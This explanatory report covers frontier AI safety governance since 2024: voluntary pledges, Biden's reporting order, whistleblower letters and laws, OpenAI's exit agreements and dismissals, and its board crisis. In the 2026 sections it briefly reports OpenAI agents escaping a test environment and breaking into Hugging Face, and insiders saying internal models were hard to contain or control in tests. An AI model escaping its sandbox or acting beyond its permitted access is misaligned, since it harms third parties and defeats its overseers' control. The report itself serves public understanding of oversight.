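# Voluntary safety commitments and mandatory government oversight of frontier AI companies since 2024

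## Where voluntary commitments and mandatory oversight stood in mid-2024

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop such models. The dangers that most worry governments are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and systems that their developers cannot control. Much of what the companies do about these dangers rests on voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that a company can withdraw or break without legal penalty. Under mandatory oversight, the law sets duties, and an authority can check compliance and impose consequences. Since 2024, companies, governments and critics have argued over how far voluntary commitments can substitute for law, and whether they lead to it or delay it.

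### From a company's own rules to a licence

Constraints on AI companies range from private policies to legal prohibitions. A private policy is the weakest, because the company decides which tests to run and can change its mind without telling anyone. Publishing the policy makes it a public pledge. Outsiders can then check whether the company follows it, but they can do little except complain if it doesn't. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example of what is now usually called a safety framework, a published policy that says which model capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

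A government that receives a company's safety pledge could also legislate. In his February 2025 essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford describes this as an implicit threat, since a company that backslides risks public anger and then a law. Breaking a pledge carries no penalty in itself, but the pledge may still matter in court if someone is harmed. Wildeford notes that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that enough companies adopt voluntarily can become the standard of reasonable care.

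The lightest legal duties come from transparency laws, which require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but let each company decide how safe is safe enough. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025. Mandatory audits go further by requiring companies to let an outside body examine their models or practices. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI director, described audits to a US Senate subcommittee as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency, because the auditor sees confidential material that the public does not (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024).

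The strictest form of oversight is licensing, under which a company needs government permission to release a model. OpenAI itself openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### What existed by June 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at President Biden's White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists promises to test systems before release, partly with independent experts; to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); and to report publicly what the systems can and cannot do. Other promises included watermarking AI-generated content and building AI that helps with cancer and climate change. Eight more companies,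 including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, when the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". The published text set no danger thresholds and named nobody to check whether the companies kept their promises.

The only legal duty on US developers came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health). The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. Until the Department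 set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. At that rate, a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, calls "a Cold War–era law". The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the government was now compelling them to hand over safety test results.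 In September, the Department proposed a rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would require companies to file quarterly reports covering their plans for the following six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The Department would keep the answers confidential.

This requirement did little more than make companies share information. Until the government wrote guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run, but they did not have to run any. Section 4.2 also gave the Department no power to block a model's release, however bad the results.

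A later president could also revoke Biden's order, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration. It was one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Four months earlier, Toner had urged Congress to write the reporting requirements into statute, but Congress had not done so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order of June 2026 included certain tasks similar to those in Biden's order but, like Biden's, did not establish formal licensing.

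Governments had meanwhile begun to set up their own testing bodies. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The United States and Singapore set up similar bodies. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* stresses that the British institute "is not a regulator", and the institute relied on companies to give it access for testing. Three of the four developers that had agreed to give it access before release had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States renamed its own the Center for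 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The most demanding pledge came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including xAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. But each company set its own thresholds, with some input from governments, and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in remarks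 printed by Tech Monitor, but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

The European Union was adopting its AI Act around mid-2024. In the United States, nobody outside a company could keep a model off the market because it was unsafe. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, made this point in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024), writing that the large technology companies decide and "Nobody else has a veto."

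### Three claims in dispute

Critics of this state of affairs argue that frontier AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The strongest form of the argument does not assume bad intentions. Toner told the senators that frontier development takes billions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of billions, and that companies can attract the best researchers only if they look like the most exciting place to work. As a result, she said, even companies trying hard to do the right thing have a strong incentive to move as fast as they can. At some companies, the launch date then determines how much safety work is done before release. Wildeford describes the same pressure as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if they were all careful, but one that cuts corners while its rivals do not can take the market.

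Strictly speaking, this is a motive to skimp on safety. It becomes a motive to avoid oversight because effective oversight must be able to delay a launch, and delay is expensive. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 seems to count against the claim. It is weaker evidence against it if a company can favour regulation in general while fighting each actual bill, or if it likes licences because they would keep out smaller competitors (a form of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves). How companies behaved once real bills arrived is better evidence than their statements in 2023.

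OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to withstand the pressure by adopting unusual structures that gave people other than investors the final say, or a path to it. The critics' second claim is that such structures do not solve the problem, and their main example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman was back within a week. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) concluded that month, in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, that only top-down government regulation could slow the technology down.

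Two of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They said their experience had taught them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The next month, current and former employees of AI companies made both claims in an open letter.

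Toner and McCauley had lost that fight, which is a reason for some caution about their account, and The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that the directors who came after them denied their allegations about Altman's conduct. Their argument doesn't depend on those allegations, only on the uncontested fact that a board with final authority used it and could not uphold its decision. But this does not settle the matter for every company, since OpenAI may not have been the best case. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, considered the question unresolved. They pointed to Denmark, where foundations often own ordinary businesses, and where such businesses seem to do about as well financially as others while taking somewhat less risk. They worried more that even if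 such a structure works, caution at one company achieves little if Microsoft or Google press ahead, and that the structure may lead regulators to do less than they should by reassuring them.

Defenders of voluntary arrangements make the third claim, that voluntary testing builds skills and habits on which later law can rest. The White House's "bridge" was an early version of this claim, and the British government hoped that its institute would develop the means to understand the risks of advanced AI and "enable its governance". The claim reflects an old problem called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can steer a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. The Center for AI Safety presents the new institutes as an attempt to escape the dilemma by gathering information quickly.

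Wildeford gives the case for trying safety practices voluntarily before legislating. Otherwise, lawmakers would be writing rules about harms that nobody has studied well, requiring safeguards that are still at an early stage, and a bad rule can last. His example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can delay clean-energy projects for four or five years. If companies try a practice first, lawmakers can see whether it is workable. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and federal aviation rules later built on them. Similarly, a company policy might become a joint pledge to government, then industry best practice, and then law if too many companies ignore the practice or it proves too weak.

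He acknowledges that this might fail. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and formally dropped the promise in early 2025. Aviation had decades to move from custom to law, whereas AI systems can go from guessing at random to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Regulators also usually learn from disasters. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it.

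Toner argued against the claim that it is too early to regulate by saying that companies aren't waiting for the science either, and keep raising money and building more capable systems. Yet many of the measures in her testimony would help governments learn about AI, such as mandatory disclosure of tests and incidents, public funding for the science of measuring AI, and outside audits. Both sides therefore want governments to learn more before they write detailed rules. They disagree mainly about whether companies should be free to withhold the information governments need to do so.

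### What outsiders cannot see

That difference matters because a company knows more about its models than any outsider does. It trains them, runs the tests and chooses which results to publish. Toner warned that without independent audits, lawmakers have to take the companies' word for what they are doing and why it is safe. Even a company's directors can lack information. In a podcast interview reported by Hetzner, Toner said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. If so, directors with the power to dismiss the chief executive found out along with the public, and a government official would probably not have known sooner. Employees might provide some of the missing information, but OpenAI's exit terms tied former employees' vested equity, the shares they had already earned, to a promise not to criticise the company.

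Disclosure alone would not be enough. Toner also testified that there was no scientifically grounded, agreed method for comparing models' capabilities or assessing their risks. A company could therefore report everything it knew and the regulator still could not tell whether a model was safe, because the company did not know either. Regulators would also need the expertise to understand what companies reported. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected the usual gap in expertise between regulators and industry to be wider in AI than in other fields, and the danger of regulatory capture to be greater.

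Supporters of voluntary commitments and of mandatory oversight can both cite this. A company with alarming results has the least reason to disclose them voluntarily, which is an argument for making disclosure mandatory. But an agency that has never tested a frontier model is poorly prepared to write rules for testing one, and in 2024 it could only start testing through voluntary access.

Judging a pledge or a law against the three claims means asking what the company promised or the law required, who could check compliance, who could stop the company, and what happened. In mid-2024, the British institute could test what companies chose to show it, the Commerce Department could read what companies had to report, and no US official could stop a release on safety grounds. The last question takes longer to answer, because companies sometimes keep promises that nobody enforces, and authorities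 don't always use their powers.

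## The 2024 open letter and the protection of employees who warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. Five of them, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had left the company and signed by name. The other six, four current employees and two former ones, signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

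### The argument of the letter

The signatories believed that AI could bring great benefits, but also harms ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that ends in human extinction. They hoped companies could avoid these harms with guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public. But they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and they did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance", a phrase that fits OpenAI's nonprofit board, were enough to change this. They gave no figures or examples for either claim.

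The signatories wrote that companies had information outsiders lacked. In mid-2024, companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. They argued that until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements let these employees raise concerns only with the companies themselves, which might be failing to address them.

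Whistleblower law did little to help the signatories, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. The paper adds that protections for private-sector workers generally depend on particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws, with New York's as the exception, protect only reports of legal violations. An engineer who thought her employer was about to release a dangerous model without enough testing might be right and still have no legal protection, since nothing required the company to test it.

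The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by taking away vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
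3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees can also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories asked for more voluntary commitments from companies with strong reasons to avoid oversight. However, a promise about exit contracts is easier to check than one about safety testing, because each departing employee can read the contract and see whether the company has kept its word. The signatories also presented employee warnings as a stopgap while government oversight was missing.

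### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would forbid him to criticise the company. In his account, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. Sayidali and colleagues value the equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical.

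Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, described a similar choice. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his account, OpenAI dismissed him shortly before nearly $1 million of his equity was due to vest and offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, but he too refused.

After Vox published documents on these practices in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements, according to VentureBeat, and that it was removing some of the harsher terms. Mowshowitz objected that saying it did not "intend to enforce" a clause was very different from revoking it, because a former employee would still have to risk money on the company not changing its mind. Kokotajlo welcomed the change but complained that OpenAI had made it only under public pressure, and that leaders who had approved the terms said they hadn't known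 about them.

The exit agreements support the signatories' case better than the text of their letter does, because the agreements are documented and OpenAI changed its practice once reporters had seen the documents. The agreements are evidence that OpenAI used its employees' earnings to discourage criticism. They don't directly show that it wanted to avoid regulation, though a regulator who depended on insiders for information would have learned less because of them.

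In a brief public reply to the letter, OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and others. She didn't address any of the four principles. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had created a hotline for staff to raise concerns anonymously, and a week earlier it had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors.

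In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards and seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' legal right to make such disclosures. The complaint avoided the gap in whistleblower law because SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. The whistleblowers could therefore challenge the restrictions as illegal without showing that building a dangerous model was illegal.

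### What insiders knew and what they left out

The letter contained no disclosures. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, warned readers hoping for shocking allegations that they would probably be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer reported the signatories' explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that they had something alarming to tell. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build such powerful systems should earn public trust, and because he did not want the letter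 to single out OpenAI.

One of the signatories was more specific when he testified at the same Senate hearing as Toner in September 2024. Saunders (2024), who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods the company had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses persisted after OpenAI's July 2023 promise to the White House to protect unreleased model weights. He also said that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for biological-weapons risk but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and that the leaders of Aschenbrenner's former team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

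The security claim illustrates the signatories' point about information. Hundreds of engineers could have noticed the weakness, while an outsider reading OpenAI's public statements would have learned only that the company said it took security seriously. Aschenbrenner had independently described poor security. He said that he shared a memo about it with the board after a major incident, that HR officially warned him for doing so, and that the company later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information in a document sent to outside researchers. Mowshowitz finds Aschenbrenner's account convincing but notes that parts could be missing or inaccurate.

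Self-selection is a more serious difficulty, because people who resign out of distrust for a company are not a fair sample of its staff, and eight of the thirteen signatories had left. The staff revolt that brought Altman back is also an unreliable measure of opinion. Aschenbrenner said that employees felt pressure to sign the letter calling for his return, and Platformer points out that their equity stood to be worth millions under Altman. The June 2024 letter therefore can't establish how common the signatories' fears were. It shows only that some well-placed people held them, and that the current OpenAI employees among them did not want their employer to know.

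Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, argued that employees who worried about catastrophic risk had always been free to say so in public, with the support of company leaders, as long as they did not share confidential information. He feared that the letter would destroy the trust behind this arrangement. In his view, the letter's fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to leak on their own judgement, when leaks from frontier companies can be dangerous. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

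The signatories had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed. But their fourth principle did not specify who would decide that the channel had failed, and in practice this would often be the employee who wanted to publish. Mowshowitz, though sympathetic to the letter, thought this principle "is asking a lot". Achiam's narrower right also has a defect. It would have let Saunders say that security worried him but perhaps not what the weakness was, and without such details outsiders cannot tell a serious warning from a general one. By August, Kokotajlo was also disputing the picture of open discussion. He told Fortune (2024) that staff trying to publish research on the risks faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying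 staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish.

Three months after signing a letter addressed to companies, Saunders asked the senators for laws. His requests were legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear contact in government, required outside testing before and after release, and an independent oversight body.

### Which demands companies and lawmakers have met

The demand to end non-disparagement agreements has come closest to success. OpenAI backed down in 2024. That October, Anthropic promised in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These are only company policies, but California has since written part of the demand into law.

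California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any contract or policy that stops certain employees from reporting serious risks, and from retaliating against those who report them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high for warnings about uncertain risks.

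SB 53's protection for employees who report breaches of the law may matter more in practice. If a law requires a company to follow its published safety framework, ignoring the framework becomes illegal, and an employee can report it without predicting a disaster. The European Union's AI Act similarly extends the Union's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Regulation therefore helps whistleblowers, even where lawmakers had other aims, by making some risky behaviour illegal.

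SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps because the reason for a dismissal is often hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 might not have helped her, though, because a consumer product can seriously endanger children without posing a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

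The law also limits protection to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not be covered. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists, the public or private safety organisations.

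California's SB 53 partly meets the letter's demand for an anonymous channel. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell officers and directors about reports every quarter. That should make it harder for managers to keep a warning from the board. But the signatories also wanted the process to reach an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which the law does not require.

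That omission became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been a contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents escaped a test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had worked on preserving the ability to monitor AI reasoning, said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of a technical error by OpenAI, and reported it within minutes.

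OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. The dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) concluded in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under self-policing a company shares only what it wants. They help AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral. On the published facts, OpenAI may have had good grounds in at least one case. Still, as in Aschenbrenner's case, the company wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the breach and decided the penalty. The dismissed researchers feared that the episode would discourage others from disagreeing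 openly, the opposite of the culture the 2024 signatories had asked for. SB 53 would probably not protect someone merely for talking to METR, since METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

Neither company policy nor SB 53 meets the demand to protect people who go public as a last resort. That demand was always the hardest to accept, for the reasons Achiam gave.

A bill in Congress would close much of the gap in federal law that the signatories complained of. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report, inside or outside the company, what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also bar contracts that force workers to take disputes to private arbitration.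 Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to the Hugging Face incident. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her, but the bill is written to cover such warnings.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. All three texts were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They supported the protections but thought the texts did not cover every pressure that keeps insiders quiet. In mid-September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined nineteen other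 organisations and five individuals, including Kokotajlo, in a letter to the Senate. They put mandatory government safety standards and independent audits first, and mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention.

### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

The accounts that emerged in 2026 were more concrete than those of 2024. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

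These emails are the strongest evidence from insiders for the claim about financial incentives. The employees wrote their warning before anything went wrong, the executives put the release schedule first in their reply, and reporters saw the messages. However, better monitoring might not have prevented the escape, and the workers, who lacked permission to speak publicly, remained anonymous.

Other insiders resigned publicly, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic and left in September. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* that Coxon had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found the company's efforts earnest, but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry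 slowed down together. His complaint was about competition, not misconduct by his employer, so a whistleblower hotline probably could not have addressed it.

His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within days, sources told Semafor that his resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. He argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026) and wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

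The largest statement by employees, "Pacing the Frontier", came between the Hugging Face incident and these resignations. AI company staff published it on 28 July, and more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The count had passed 1,300 by 4 August (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

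The 2024 signatories were mostly former or anonymous employees criticising their employers. The 2026 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Their signatures partly answer the objection about self-selection, because they show that concern about the pace of development reached well beyond people who had quit. But signing a statement alongside the chief executive is much safer than signing one about the company's exit contracts, so the long list of names is little evidence that employees felt free to criticise their own company.

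The demands also changed. The 2024 signatories wanted companies to do four things immediately. The 2026 signatories asked Washington to help build something for later use, and did not ask any company to slow down. Wildeford told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause. Outside experts told her that no company could credibly slow down alone, so the companies wanted a neutral party to verify that everyone was doing so. Altman moved in a similar direction. He said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

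In the July statement, executives acknowledged that the world lacked the means to slow every company down together, which supports part of the 2024 argument about incentives. But the statement did not commit its signatories to accept a regulator who could delay an imminent launch, and an executive can support future tools for a slowdown while resisting such a regulator.

Employees who criticised their own executives stayed anonymous, as most of the OpenAI signatories had in 2024. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Researchers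 and employees with direct knowledge of the implications feared executives would choose profits over safety. Some insiders thought the technical problems were fixable, while others thought companies should stop training new models entirely.

Two dozen sources are not enough to show how many employees "many" refers to, and Mills did not publish documents that would let readers check the claims about control. But the companies did not deny the difficulty. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "The hardest safety work is still ahead," added that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and cited a recent delay in training a model.

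Staff at both companies were also debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would make the 2024 signatories' point about information more pressing, because customers and independent researchers can't examine a model that never leaves the company. Unless the company gave outside evaluators access, its employees would be almost the only people able to warn anyone about the model.

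## Whether corporate governance restrained OpenAI and Anthropic

The signatories of the 2024 letter doubted that special corporate structures could overcome financial incentives. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic offer some evidence on whether they were right.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors could not elect them. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first backers. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

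OpenAI's cap on investor returns addressed the remote possibility that AI would one day earn almost unlimited profits. It did little to change everyday incentives, because an investor far below a hundredfold return gains from each successful product much as any shareholder would. Employees also held stakes in the subsidiary. The main remaining safeguard was therefore the board's power to dismiss the chief executive.

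The board used this power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board but offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Other investors pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

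Nobody legally overruled the directors, but they gave way because OpenAI depended on its researchers and on computing power from Microsoft, and a board cannot order employees to stay or a supplier to keep supplying. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same research at a company with no nonprofit above it, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to back down. The employees' motives were probably mixed, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but many also admired Altman, and the directors had explained very little of their reasoning to them.

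Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. If that is right, the episode is a less direct test of the critics' claim than it first appears, because the directors weren't trying to stop a dangerous product and employees never had to choose between their shares and a specific warning. Some employees might have chosen differently if they had faced that choice. Still, investors and employees defeated a board they had no vote on, and they could do the same to a board with a better reason for acting.

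### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would receive shares in the new corporation and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The corporation would run the business, and the board would give up the nonprofit control it was supposed to protect.

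Public benefit status gives directors some protection. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price. But the law mostly lets directors put the mission first and rarely requires them to. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so people whom the company harms cannot enforce its public purpose.

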